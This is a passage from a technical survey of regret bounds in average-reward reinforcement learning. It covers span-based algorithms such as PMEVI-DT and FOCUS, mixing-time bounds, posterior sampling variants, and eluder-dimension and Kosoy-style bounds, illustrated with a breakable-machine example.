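Bartlett and Tewari claim a stronger lower bound, proportional to the one-way diameter times √(SAT) for every T above SA. This cannot be right as stated, because at T = 4SA a large enough one-way diameter would make the regret exceed T, which is impossible with rewards between 0 and 1. Their proof sketch counts regret over a number of test steps proportional to T times the square of the one-way diameter, which is more steps than the learner has.

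The square root is achievable because large changes in value are rare. Suppose the untested lever breaks the machine on one pull in a thousand and a restart takes 1,000 steps on average. The biases of the two states then differ by 500. A quantity with two possible values 500 apart can have a variance of up to 62,500, but here the variance of the next state's bias is only about 250 per step. Over a long run, the sum of these variances is at most on the order of span × T instead of span² × T. The estimation errors grow with the square root of that sum, which gives √(span × SAT).

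The learner also has to avoid a factor of √S. UCRL2's confidence intervals are wide because they bound the error for every possible bias function at once. A learner that already has a rough estimate of the bias function can use a narrower interval for that one function.

Zhang and Ji's algorithm EBF, from *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019), estimates the bias from the learner's own trips between states. If the learner acts optimally on a trip, its total reward minus the gain for each step equals, on average, the bias of the first state minus that of the last. In the good world, a broken machine earns nothing for D steps while the gain is 1, so the estimate is −D, which is the correct difference. Mistakes distort the estimate only by as much as the regret they cause, so a learner with low regret also gets good estimates of the bias.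 EBF was the first algorithm to reach the optimal order, but it needs an upper bound on the span, and no efficient method is known for its policy selection step.

*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) removed both limitations. Its algorithm, PMEVI-DT, starts from the confidence intervals of UCRL2 or a similar algorithm and limits the span of its plans in three steps.

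1. **Estimate.** For each pair of states, the learner estimates the difference in bias from its trips back and forth. The margin of error shrinks with the number of trips and grows with an estimate of the regret so far.
2. **Cap.** It assumes that the span is at most T^(1/5), where T is the length of the run.
3. **Project.** After each round of optimistic value iteration, it replaces the values with the largest ones that are no higher than before and satisfy all the limits from the first two steps. This takes one linear program per state.

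In each round, the learner also limits how far an optimistic choice of transition probabilities can raise the expected value above the estimate from its data. Boone and Zhang call this mitigation.

The cap replaces prior knowledge of the span with a long run. It is 10 for a run of 100,000 steps and 100 for a run of ten billion, and the theorem applies once it is at least the true span. The regret is then of order

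√(span × SAT) + span × S^(5/2) A^(3/2) T^(9/20),

up to logarithmic factors. Fruit and colleagues had suspected in 2018 that no learner could replace D with the span without prior knowledge, and this result shows that one can.

The first term needs a correction when the span is very small. Shihab and colleagues note that the span can be zero even when there is something to learn. If several levers give random rewards and none affects the state, the learner still has to find the best one, which leads to regret of order √(SAT). Such bounds should therefore use 1 in place of any span below 1.

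The second term grows almost as fast as the first, since its exponent of T is 9/20, just below 1/2. It is smaller than the first only when T^(1/20) exceeds √span × S²A, or T > span¹⁰ S⁴⁰ A²⁰. For a span of 10, ten states and two actions, that is about 10⁵⁶ steps.

Boone and Zhang's experiments also show little practical gain so far. They tested PMEVI-DT on river-swim, a small standard problem that is hard for its size. When they supplied information about the bias in advance, regret fell sharply. Without this information, PMEVI-DT had nearly the same regret as the older algorithms it builds on. Most of the regret came early, when the learner had no useful estimate of the bias, and those early data then distorted the estimate for a long time.

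### The price of not knowing the span

*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, March 2026) greatly reduced the required run length with a simpler algorithm, FOCUS (Fully Optimizing Clipped UCB Solver). FOCUS assumes known rewards and estimates only the transition probabilities. Whenever the number of times the learner has tried some state-action pair reaches a power of two, it runs value iteration on the observed frequencies, with a discount factor of 1 − 1/T. Each round of value iteration adds a bonus to every pair, which is larger for pairs that the learner has tried less often or whose next state varies more in value. It also clips all values to at most H above the lowest, as SCAL does. The learner repeats these rounds until the values have nearly stopped changing, then takes the action with the highest value in each state.

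Earlier discounted algorithms of this type ran only one round per time step and started from the highest possible value, the effective horizon, which here would be T. The effect of that starting value would take about T steps to fade, so it would distort the learner's choices for the whole run.

If the learner knows the span and sets H to twice its value, the regret is of order √(V × SA) + Γ × span × SA, up to logarithmic factors. V is the variance of the next state's value, summed over the steps of the run. In a deterministic environment V is zero, so the bound depends on T only through the logarithmic factors. In general, V is at most of order span × T in a long run, which gives the optimal √(span × SAT) after about span × S³A steps. A learner that doesn't know the span sets H = √(T/(S³A)) instead. This H reaches the span after span² S³A steps, and from then on the regret has the optimal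 order, where a span below 1 again counts as 1.

The table compares these run lengths for a span of 10, ten states and two actions, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Order of the regret bound | Needs a bound on the span | Efficient to compute | Steps until the order is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REGAL.C | span × S√(AT) | yes | no | never |
| SCAL | span × √(ΓSAT) | yes | yes | never |
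| EBF | √(span × SAT) | yes | no | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| PMEVI-DT | √(span × SAT) | no | yes | 10⁵⁶ |
| FOCUS, span known | √(span × SAT) | yes | yes | 2 × 10⁴ |
| FOCUS, span unknown | √(span × SAT) | no | yes | 2 × 10⁵ |

"Never" applies to the proven bound. The algorithm itself may do better.

Part of the gap between the last two rows is unavoidable. Zamir and colleagues prove this with two environments that differ in a single transition. In both, the learner starts in state 1, where staying gives a reward of 1/2. Trying to leave gives no reward and reaches state 2 with probability 1/B. Staying in state 2 gives a reward of 1. In the first environment, the learner can stay in state 2 forever, so the best gain is 1 and the span is B. In the second, the action of staying in state 2 sends the learner back to state 1, so the best policy never leaves state 1 and the span is 1/2.

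The learner cannot tell the two environments apart until it reaches state 2. If it never goes there, it loses 1/2 per step in the first environment. If it goes, it loses an average of B/2 − 1/2 over the trip in the second environment, or 499.5 for B = 1,000. A learner that knows the span is at most 1/2 can rule out the first environment and avoid state 2.

To turn this into a theorem, suppose that, for fixed S and A, some algorithm guarantees regret of order √(span × T) + span^α without knowing the span, where α is below 2. Let B be proportional to √T.

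- In the first environment, the guarantee is then of order T^(3/4) + T^(α/2). For large T, this is much less than T, so the learner has to make the trip.
- In the second environment, the trip costs an amount proportional to √T. The guarantee there is also proportional to √T, but with a constant that does not depend on B, so a large enough ratio of B to √T makes the trip cost more than the guarantee allows.

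With α = 2, the first guarantee would be of order T and the argument would fail. The extra term must therefore grow at least as fast as the square of the span, as it does for FOCUS. When the span is known, the term grows only in proportion to it. According to Zamir and colleagues, no such gap exists for a learner that has a simulator and can sample state 2 without travelling there.

Knowing the span in advance does not entirely remove the initial period of high regret. Zamir and colleagues also prove that for any run length T up to DSA/32 steps, every algorithm, even one that knows the span, has expected regret of at least T/4 in some environment with diameter at most D.

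### Bounds based on the mixing time

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning via Markov Chain Concentration* (Ortner, 2018) obtains the optimal order by a different method. Its algorithm, OSP (Optimistic Sample Path), compares whole policies and needs no confidence interval for each transition, which also avoids the extra √S. To evaluate a policy that it may never have followed, the learner assembles a run from its records. It starts in some state, finds an unused record of the policy's action there, moves to the next state in that record, and continues until no suitable record is left. It then adds a margin proportional to √(mixing time / run length) to the run's average reward. The margin grows with the mixing time because successive rewards depend more on each other when a policy mixes slowly, so each one adds less to the estimate.

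The learner follows the policy with the highest total for as many steps as the pieced-together run contains, or for √(T/(SA)) steps if that is longer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

4 log(8T²/δ) √(t_mix SAT),

where t_mix is the mixing time of the slowest policy and the learner must know an upper bound on it.

This short formula holds only for very long runs. The required length grows with the square of t_mix and with the fourth power of 1/μ, where μ is the smallest positive share of time that any policy spends in any state. For the machine in the bad world with D = 100, the safe lever takes 138 steps to mix, and the policy that always breaks the machine keeps it running for only one step in 101. With δ = 0.05, the theorem applies only to runs of at least about 8 × 10²¹ steps, whereas the UCRL2 bound for D = 100 falls below T after 2.27 billion steps. OSP must also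 evaluate all A^S policies. Ortner calls it impractical and presents it mainly as a simple way to prove the bound.

The assumption is also demanding, because the starting state must eventually stop mattering under every policy, including policies that no sensible learner would follow. Suppose we add a button that keeps a broken machine switched off. A policy that pulls the safe lever while the machine is up and presses this button while it is down never changes the machine's state. Its mixing time is infinite, so Ortner's theorem no longer applies, although the best policy, the span and the diameter do not change.

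Several model-free methods, which improve a policy or a value estimate directly without estimating transition probabilities, rely on the same assumption. Boone and Zhang list one with regret of order √(t_mix² t_hit AT), where t_hit is the time needed to reach a given state under any policy. Powell, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Average Reward MDPs Without Mixing*, remove the mixing time for policy optimization, which is model-free. Their algorithm achieves regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, if the data cover the environment well enough and there is a recurrent state, to which every policy returns within a finite expected time. The algorithm draws the length of each episode at random, which lets the proof use the fact that the process starts afresh at each return to that state.

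A recurrent state thus acts as a reset built into the environment. An environment that cycles through its states in a fixed order has a recurrent state, although it never mixes. The machine with the extra button has no recurrent state, because the policy that leaves everything unchanged keeps the machine in whatever state it started in, working or broken.

### Which measure is smallest

The span is the smallest of the three, up to a constant. It never exceeds the diameter, and by Zurek and Chen's result it is at most three times the mixing time of the slowest policy. The diameter and this mixing time do not bound each other, as the examples show (with an average restart time of 100 steps).

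| Environment | Bias span | Diameter | Mixing time of the slowest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever always breaks the machine | 50 | 100 | 138 |
| Lever never breaks the machine | 100 | infinite | 138 |
| Lever always breaks it, extra off button | 50 | 100 | infinite |
| Bartlett and Tewari's two states | 10 | infinite | infinite |

The diameter is infinite when some state is unreachable, even if the agent has no reason to go there. The mixing time is infinite when even one policy can get stuck or cycle forever. The span is finite in all four environments because it depends only on how much reward the agent loses by starting in a worse state under an optimal policy.

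None of the span-based theorems covers environments with traps, however. If the machine in the bad world never restarts, the best achievable gain depends on whether it is up or down at the start, so the environment is not weakly communicating, as the theorems require.

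## Posterior sampling with episodes the learner makes itself

UCRL2 and the span-based algorithms search for the best environment that the data still allow. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) instead draws an environment at random. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over environments, and repeats three steps.

1. **Draw.** It picks one environment at random according to the current distribution.
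2. **Act.** It computes the best policy for that environment and follows it for a while.
3. **Update.** It revises the distribution by Bayes' rule, using what it has observed.

Posterior sampling goes back to a 1933 paper by Thompson, so many authors call it Thompson sampling. Strens applied it to reinforcement learning in 2000 as a heuristic. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved a regret bound for it, to their knowledge the first for any algorithm not based on optimism. The learner explores because its draws differ, and it stops exploring as the draws become similar with more data.

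### Two rounds with the machine

Suppose no one resets the environment, a broken machine takes D = 100 steps on average to restart, the bad world has prior probability 0.2, and the learner keeps each policy for 20 steps.

Suppose the learner draws the bad world in the first round. It pulls the safe lever 20 times, collects 10 and learns nothing about the other lever, so the probability stays at 0.2. In the second round it draws the good world and starts pulling the untested lever. If the true world is good, the first pull proves it, and the learner draws the good world from then on. If the true world is bad, the machine breaks and the probability of the bad world rises to 1, but the learner keeps its policy until the round ends. If the machine restarts before then, which happens about one time in six, the learner breaks it again.

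Over a long run, this learner has a Bayesian regret of about 13.7. Testing at the first step and acting on the result immediately would give 9.9. About half of the difference comes from rounds spent on the safe lever in the good world, and the rest from repeated breakages.

### Why the drawn model can stand in for the true one

The proof rests on one observation. If the true environment M really comes from the prior, then, given everything the learner has seen so far, M has exactly the distribution from which the learner draws its model M′. For any quantity g that the past data determine as a function of the environment,

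E[g(M) | history] = E[g(M′) | history].

Consider first the setting of Osband and colleagues, with a reset every H steps. Write V(M, π) for the expected reward of policy π over one episode in M, π* for the best policy in M, and π′ for the best policy in M′, which is the one the learner follows. The regret of the episode is

V(M, π*) − V(M, π′) = [V(M, π*) − V(M′, π′)] + [V(M′, π′) − V(M, π′)].

The first bracket averages to zero because it compares the same function evaluated on two environments with the same distribution. With H = 20, for example, the machine's best episode yields 20 in the good world and 10.5 in the bad one, where the learner can break the machine on the last step. At the start, the best values in the true environment and the drawn model both average 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10.5 = 18.1, although they differ whenever the draw is wrong.

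This removes the unknown best policy π* from the calculation. What remains is the gap between the reward the model predicts for π′ and the reward π′ really earns. If the rewards are known, the gap is, on average, the sum over the states the learner visits of

Σ [P′(x | s) − P(x | s)] V′(x),

where V′(x) is the expected remaining reward from x in the drawn model. Errors about states that the learner doesn't visit therefore drop out of the regret.

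The rest follows the UCRL2 proof. Osband and colleagues use similar confidence intervals, and the identity implies that the drawn model is exactly as likely as the true one to fall outside them. Since the values of V′ span at most H, the Bayesian regret is of order HS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. The learner never computes the intervals, which appear only in the proof, and only has to solve one ordinary MDP per episode. In simulations, PSRL had much lower regret than UCRL2. Osband and colleagues attribute this to UCRL2 allowing for the worst error in every state-action pair at once.

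The bound holds for any prior, including priors under which data about one state are informative about others.

### When to draw again

Without resets, the learner has to decide when a round ends. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, explain why a fixed length is unsuitable. Changing policy at regular intervals can lead to regret proportional to T, and rounds that are too short may prevent the learner from ever finding the best policy. Using UCRL2's doubling rule in PSRL seems a natural alternative.

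The proof fails when the length of a round depends on what happens during it. Let L be that length, g* the best true gain and g′ the best gain in the drawn model. The term that averaged to zero becomes L(g* − g′). It still averages to zero if L is fixed when the model is drawn. Otherwise, L depends on the true environment and the policy the learner drew, so the product need not average to zero. UCRL2 is unaffected because its g′ is at least g* with high probability, which makes the product zero or negative for any L.

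Osband and Van Roy found this error in the proof for lazy PSRL, which Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári proposed in *Bayesian Optimal Control of Smoothly Parameterized Systems* (2014). Lazy PSRL draws a new sample from the posterior when the determinant of a matrix that accumulates the learner's data has doubled.

Their counterexample has one state and one action. The reward is either always 1 or always 0, with equal probability. The learner draws a new model from its posterior as soon as it collects a reward of 1, or after 1,000 steps. Its first draw is wrong half the time.

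- If the true reward is 1 and the learner draws 0, the error lasts one step.
- If the true reward is 0 and the learner draws 1, the error lasts 1,000 steps.

Over 1,000 steps, the sum of g* − g′ therefore averages 1/4 − 1,000/4 = −249.75 instead of zero. The note gives this number with the opposite sign. When the sum is negative, the faulty argument overstates the regret, so an upper bound still holds. But if the learner instead draws again at the first reward of 0, the sum averages +249.75 and the argument understates the regret by that amount.

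Osband and Van Roy conclude that the theorem should be treated as a conjecture. It may well hold for the algorithm, and experiments without resets had gone well.

The stopping rule must limit each episode's length, and the limit must be known at the time of the draw. Using only the learner's own history isn't enough, since lazy PSRL's rule already does that. Ouyang and colleagues added such a limit in 2017. According to *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (Xu, Dong and Van Roy, 2022), Ouyang's learner draws again when a count has doubled or when the current episode has become longer than the previous one.

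A short calculation shows why this works. Round k has length L_k, which is at most L_(k−1) + 1. Per step, the drawn model's best gain falls short of the maximum reward by 1 − g′, which is never negative, so

L_k(1 − g′) ≤ (L_(k−1) + 1)(1 − g′).

The learner knows L_(k−1) when it draws a model, so the identity lets us replace g′ with g* on the right-hand side in expectation. The expected sum of L_k(g* − g′) over all rounds is then at most the expected number of rounds. Until a count doubles, each round is one step longer than the last, so m such rounds take about m²/2 steps. The number of rounds is therefore of order √(SAT), up to logarithmic factors, and the Bayesian regret is of order span × S√(AT).

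### Drawing again at random

Xu and colleagues use a simpler rule in their algorithm, Continuing PSRL. At each step, the learner draws a new model with probability 1 − γ and otherwise keeps its policy. The length of a round then does not depend on the environment or the policy, so the identity applies again.

The rule also determines how far ahead the learner plans. A round lasts at least h more steps with probability γ^h, so the expected total reward until the next draw equals the discounted reward with discount factor γ. The learner therefore picks the policy with the highest discounted reward in the drawn model. Regret is still undiscounted, and γ is only a parameter of the algorithm.

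The bound uses the reward averaging time τ. A policy's τ is the smallest number such that, from any starting state and over any number of steps n, its expected total reward is within τ of n times its gain. For an optimal policy, τ lies between half the bias span and the full span. In the bad world, τ equals the full span, D/2.

Xu and colleagues assume that the prior gives probability 1 to weakly communicating environments in which an optimal policy has an averaging time of at most τ. With γ = 1 − √(SA/T), the Bayesian regret is of order

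τS√(AT),

up to logarithmic factors. For two states, two actions and a million steps, this γ is 0.998, so the learner draws a new model every 500 steps on average and about 2,000 times in all. If each change of policy costs at most an amount of order τ, the changes together cost at most the order of τ√(SAT), which is within the bound. A learner that doesn't know T can divide the run into stretches that double in length and raise γ at the start of each. With a fixed γ, the average regret per step need not go to zero.

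The random rule needs no counts, which are of little use in a large environment where the learner may never see the same state twice. In simulations on a six-state river-swim problem without resets, Continuing PSRL did about as well as the algorithm by Ouyang and colleagues and much better than a method by Theocharous and colleagues (2018) that doubles the length of each round. Xu and colleagues also added random redrawing to bootstrapped DQN, a neural-network method, and tested it on a version of river-swim with longer feature vectors as observations. Its regret grew sublinearly, whereas a standard DQN learner that took a random action 10 per cent of the time had linear regret. The theorem does not cover this second experiment because the network only approximates a posterior.

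### A worst-case bound and its revision

The identity is no help in proving a worst-case bound, because the true environment need not come from the prior.

Agrawal and Jia (2022), in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore reintroduce optimism. Their learner changes its policy by UCRL2's doubling rule. For each state-action pair it has tried often enough, it samples on the order of S sets of transition probabilities instead of one, from a posterior with deliberately increased variance. It treats each sample as a separate action and computes the best policy for this enlarged MDP, so the plan uses the most favourable samples. With high probability, the planned gain is not much below the best true gain, regardless of how long a round lasts.

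If the rewards are known and the diameter D is finite, then with high probability the regret is of order DS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. The learner doesn't need to know D. UCRL2 has regret of the same order, but the practical advantage here is that any ordinary MDP solver can compute the plan. Agrawal and Jia don't know whether the extra draws are necessary or only make the proof easier.

In its first version, *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2017) stated a bound of order D√(SAT) for runs of at least S⁵A steps, which is lower than the later bound by a factor of √S. The proof used a lemma about estimating the expected value of the next state from the frequencies observed after n tries of an action. According to the lemma, if every state has a value between 0 and D, the error of this estimate is at most D√(2 log(1/ρ)/n) with probability 1 − ρ, even for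 the worst choice of values and for any number of states.

A small example contradicts this. Suppose an action leads to each of 1,000 states with equal probability and the learner has tried it ten times. If we assign the value D to the states it has reached, at most ten, and 0 to all others, then the estimate is D but the true expected value is at most D/100, so the error is always at least 0.99 D. By the lemma, the error should be below 0.38 D at least half the time. Zhang and Ji give a counterexample of this type in an appendix to *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* and conclude that the algorithm may not achieve the claimed bound.

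The lemma fails even with more data. Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, show that for equally likely states and large n, the error is typically about D√((S − 1)/(2πn)). With 101 states, this is about 4D/√n, more than three times the lemma's bound at ρ = 1/2. The 2022 bound includes the factor √S again.

### Environments that are not MDPs

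These results all concern finite-state MDPs. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) allows any countable set of environments, including partially observable ones and ones where the next observation depends on the whole history. The prior must give the true environment positive probability.

The reward at step t has weight γ_t, and the weights have a finite sum. The learner keeps each policy for a round of one effective horizon. A round that starts at step t ends when the total weight of the remaining steps falls below a fraction ε_t of its value at the start of the round, where ε_t slowly goes to zero. The length of a round depends only on the time step, so the stopping problem does not arise.

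Let V*(h) be the best achievable discounted reward after history h, divided by the remaining weight so that it lies between 0 and 1. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected difference between V* and the learner's own value goes to zero in every environment of the set. To get from there to regret, they need a recoverability assumption. An environment is recoverable if

sup over π of | E*[V*(h_t)] − E_π[V*(h_t)] | → 0 as t → ∞,

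where h_t is the history before step t, E* averages over the histories that the optimal policy for the environment produces, and E_π over those that π produces. In other words, an agent that follows even the worst policy until step t and then switches to the optimal one must lose almost nothing from then on, compared with an agent that was optimal from the start.

The theorem also requires the weights to be positive and decreasing and the effective horizon to grow more slowly than t. Undiscounted regret is then sublinear. Leike and colleagues give no rate and think one is probably impossible for such large classes.

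Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discounting. In the bad world with D = 100 and γ_t = 0.99^t, an agent can always break the machine just before step t, and the difference in the formula stays at 0.25. This environment is therefore not recoverable, although the machine always restarts eventually. With the weights γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows, so a 100-step repair takes up a shrinking share of it. The difference falls to about 0.17 at step 10,000 and 0.024 at step one million. Leike and colleagues state that with a growing horizon, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent sees only part of the state.

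Posterior sampling can explore too much even where every mistake is recoverable. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one lever gives a reward of 1 − ε, one of n others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and a run of 1,000 steps, a learner that always pulls the first lever has a regret of 10. A posterior sampler tries the others one by one and has a regret of about 500, because it ignores the reward it loses while searching.

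If a broken machine never restarts, the difference in the formula stays at 1/2 under any discounting, and the regret theorem does not apply. The result about V* still holds, but only because it compares policies from the current state onwards. Leike and colleagues add that a learner with this property has to explore every trap, since any might contain "hidden treasure", and that a posterior sampler explores a trap whenever it draws a model in which the trap looks harmless, however improbable that model is.

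## Learning about states never visited

The regret bounds for UCRL2, the span-based algorithms and posterior sampling all grow with the number of states. This is unavoidable if the learner knows nothing else about its environment, because the lower bound also grows with the number of states. But that number is often enormous. A room with 30 lamps that can each be on or off has more than a billion states, and no learner can try every action in all of them.

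If the learner's prior treats the transition probabilities of each state-action pair as independent of all the others, an observation changes its beliefs only about the pair observed. Even after a million steps, the learner knows as little about an unvisited state as it did at the start.

A structured hypothesis class lets a learner use data from some states to make predictions about others. Suppose a factory has 101 copies of the machine with two levers, numbered 0 to 100 in order of speed, and the learner can walk from any machine to any other. It knows that the untested lever breaks machine x with probability p(x) = a + bx, but it doesn't know a and b. It tries this lever on machines 0 and 100 until it knows both probabilities to within 0.01. For every machine in between, p(x) is a weighted average of p(0) and p(100), so the learner also knows it to within 0.01 without having visited any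 of those 99 machines.

Extrapolation in this sense means that the hypotheses that still fit the data all make nearly the same prediction for an unvisited state. Whether they do depends on both the data and the class. If the learner had tested machines 0 and 1 to the same accuracy, it would have learned almost nothing about machine 100. The hypotheses p(x) = 0 and p(x) = x/100 differ by only 0.01 at machine 1, but machine 100 never breaks under the first and always breaks under the second.

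### The eluder dimension

The eluder dimension measures how long a learner can keep finding places where its data don't yet settle the prediction. Russo and Van Roy introduced it for bandits, which are problems without changing states. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, extended it to transitions. An input x, such as a state-action pair, depends on earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ at tolerance ε if, for any two hypotheses f and f′ in the class,

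Σ |f(xᵢ) − f′(xᵢ)|² ≤ ε² implies |f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε.

An input x depends on earlier inputs if any two hypotheses that nearly agree on those inputs must also nearly agree on x. The eluder dimension at tolerance ε is the length of the longest sequence in which no input depends on the ones before it, at some fixed tolerance of at least ε.

In the factory, the sequence 0, 100 cannot continue, because every other machine depends on these two. The sequence 0, 1, 100 is longer, because machines 0 and 1 do not determine machine 100 at a tolerance of 0.01. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence, so it is at least 3, although the class has only two unknown numbers. The longest sequence corresponds to a learner that chooses its tests badly.

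For linear classes, Osband and Van Roy prove an upper bound on the dimension that grows with the number of parameters and only logarithmically with 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, their formula gives about 125 for the factory. The dimension can never exceed the number of inputs, so this bound adds nothing when there are only 101 machines. But the formula still gives about 125 for a million machines with speeds in the same range.

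A short description of the environment does not guarantee a low eluder dimension. Suppose a door opens only when the learner enters the right 20 binary digits, and a wrong entry clears the keypad. Twenty digits describe each hypothesis completely, and the learner can start again within 20 steps of any mistake. But each failed attempt rules out only one of 1,048,576 codes, so the eluder dimension is 1,048,575, and finding the code takes about 10.5 million steps on average. If the learner only had to predict whether a random code opens the door, it could always answer "no" and almost always be right. Osband and Van Roy make the general point that a class that is easy for prediction can take arbitrarily long to learn to control.

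### From the dimension to a regret bound

Osband and Van Roy apply the eluder dimension to PSRL, the posterior sampling algorithm from the previous section, in a setting that resets every H steps. Their proof bounds how often the learner can visit a state-action pair whose outcome it cannot yet predict.

1. Before each episode, consider all hypotheses whose predictions on the past data differ from the best fit by a total squared error of at most β. With high probability, both the true environment and the drawn one are among them.
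2. Suppose two of these hypotheses differ by more than ε at the current pair. Their total squared difference on the past data is at most 4β. If the current pair depends on some group of past pairs, that group alone contributes more than ε² to this total. The current pair therefore depends on fewer than 4β/ε² separate groups.
3. In a long enough sequence of pairs, some pair must depend on many separate groups. With an eluder dimension of d_E, uncertainty above ε can therefore occur at most (4β/ε² + H) × d_E times. The H is there because the learner does not use new data until the episode ends.

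The number of states does not appear in this count. With known rewards, the Bayesian regret is of order

Kσ √(d_K × d_E × T),

up to logarithmic factors. K measures how strongly the expected future reward reacts to a change in the average next state, and σ measures the noise in the transitions. The Kolmogorov dimension d_K describes the size of the class: the number of hypotheses needed to approximate every member to within α grows like (1/α) to the power d_K. For the factory, d_K is 2.

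The bound also covers environments with infinitely many states, but without structure it is worse than the tabular bounds. If the transition probabilities can take any values, d_E can be SA and d_K nearly S²A, which gives S^(3/2) A√T before multiplying by the factor K.

The proof relies on every episode starting from the same distribution over states, regardless of how the previous one ended. Osband and Van Roy close by asking whether their analysis extends to learning without these resets.

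### An answer without resets

Kosoy answered this question in 2019 with a theorem about posterior sampling in environments with finitely many states and a known reward for each state. The theorem uses discounted regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and three dimensions of the hypothesis class.

- **D_RVO**, named after Russo, Van Roy and Osband, is a variant of the eluder dimension. Instead of a fixed tolerance, it allows any way of weighting errors at each state-action pair and takes the longest sequence over all of them.
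- **D_MB**, the Minkowski–Bouligand dimension, plays the role of d_K. It is zero for a finite class.
- **D_loc**, the local dimension, is the number of independent directions in which the next-state distribution of a single pair can vary across hypotheses. If a lever can lead to only two states, it is at most 2.

The fourth quantity is the maximal bias span τ, which is the largest bias span of any hypothesis in the class. For the original machine with an average restart time of 100 steps, τ is 100, the span in the good world. As γ approaches 1, the Bayesian regret is at most a constant times

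τ D_loc √((D_MB + 1) D_RVO (1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))).

Over a horizon of h = 1/(1 − γ) steps, this corresponds to a total loss of order √(h ln h), much like the √T of the undiscounted bounds. If the class contains only two hypotheses, D_RVO is at most 1, D_MB is 0 and D_loc is at most 2, even if the environment has a billion states. But the theorem does not specify the constant and describes only the limit, so it does not determine how long a real run must be.

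The learner draws a new hypothesis every N steps. Its regret has three parts.

- **Model error.** Each wrong prediction costs at most the error times the difference in value between states. The eluder argument limits the sum of these errors and produces the main term.
- **Delay.** The learner ignores new data until the next draw, which costs on the order of τ D_loc D_RVO (1 − γ)N.
- **Changes of plan.** A round may end in a state that is bad for the next plan. This costs at most about τ/N.

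Longer rounds increase the delay but reduce the number of plan changes. Kosoy chooses a round length N of order 1/√(1 − γ), ignoring the dimensions and a logarithm, which makes the regret from each about as small as the main term. Rounds of a fixed length can lead to linear regret, as the previous section explained, but Kosoy's rounds get longer as the horizon grows. With D_loc = 2, D_RVO = 10 and a horizon of a million steps, each round lasts 60 steps.

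For continuous classes, the definition of D_RVO is too permissive and can make the dimension too large. Suppose the untested lever breaks every machine in the factory with the same unknown probability. Tests on one machine then give an estimate for all the others, so the eluder dimension is 1. But D_RVO allows a different weighting for each machine, so the required accuracy can be 0.1 at the first, 0.01 at the second, 0.001 at the third, and so on. Results from earlier machines are then never accurate enough for the next one, and D_RVO equals the number of machines, as if their probabilities were unrelated.

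This looks repairable, because Kosoy's proof uses one fixed weighting and only needs tolerances above roughly √(1 − γ). The same argument should work with a dimension measured at that tolerance. For linear classes, this dimension grows only logarithmically with the horizon.

### The condition on traps

The theorem is useful only if τ is finite. This requires that, under every hypothesis in the class, the best long-run average reward is the same from all states. If the prior includes a world where a broken machine never restarts, τ is infinite and the bound is vacuous, however unlikely that world is.

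A weaker condition would be that no action reduces the expected long-run reward. For example, a machine might either work forever or break forever, with equal probability, whichever lever the learner pulls first. The choice of lever doesn't affect the expected long-run reward, so the weaker condition holds. But the two outcomes have different long-run rewards, so τ is infinite. Kosoy considered proving the bound under the weaker condition an open problem.

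Other work on regret without resets makes similar assumptions. *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) states that sublinear regret requires a gain that does not depend on the starting state, and that all earlier work on average-reward regret assumed this or something stronger.

Structure reduces the number of experiments the learner needs, but not the regret from each failed one. The factor τ remains in the bound because the learner still has to find its own way back.

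*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear Mixture MDPs of Bounded Span* (2024) shows that, in general, regret has to grow with both the dimension d and the span, with a lower bound of order d√(span × T). In a linear mixture MDP, the transition probabilities are linear in d unknown parameters, with known coefficients. The hard example has only two states, with rewards 0 and 1. Each action sets d − 1 on/off switches, and one combination gives the best chance of reaching the state with reward 1. With d = 11 there are 1,024 actions, but the lower bound grows with d, not with the number of actions.

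Kosoy's result concerns regret averaged over a prior. *Sample-efficient Learning of Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with General Function Approximation* (He, Zhong and Yang, 2024) proves a regret bound that does not need a prior. Its algorithm, LOOP, uses optimism and changes its policy rarely. The bound grows as √T times a polynomial in the span and a new complexity measure related to the eluder dimension. The state space may be infinite, but the learner must know the span in advance. Earlier work by Chen and colleagues also used the eluder dimension without resets, but it required a finite diameter.

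### An earlier bound based on entropy

Neither Kosoy's dimensions nor He and colleagues' complexity measure depends on how plausible each hypothesis is, so a learner that is almost certain of the right hypothesis gets the same bound as one that considers them all equally likely. Kosoy's earlier essay *Entropic Regret I* accounts for plausibility through the entropy of the prior, which measures the learner's initial uncertainty. A uniform prior over 1,000 hypotheses has an entropy of 6.9 nats. If one hypothesis has probability 0.99 and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is only 0.125 nats.

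The essay considers deterministic environments, where each action in each state always has the same result. Its prediction dimension resembles the eluder dimension but needs no tolerance, because a single observation of a state-action pair shows its result. A pair depends on the data if all hypotheses that exactly fit the data predict the same result for it. The dimension D is again the length of the longest sequence in which no pair depends on the ones before it.

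D can be small in cellular automata. One example is a ring of 100 cells, each on or off, where a cell's next state depends on itself, its two neighbours and one of two actions. The total reward is the average of a local reward that depends on the same three cells. The ring has about 10³⁰ states but only eight local patterns. The learner has to find out what each pattern leads to under each action and what reward it gives, so D is at most 8 × 2 + 8 = 24. After that, it can predict what happens in configurations it has never seen.

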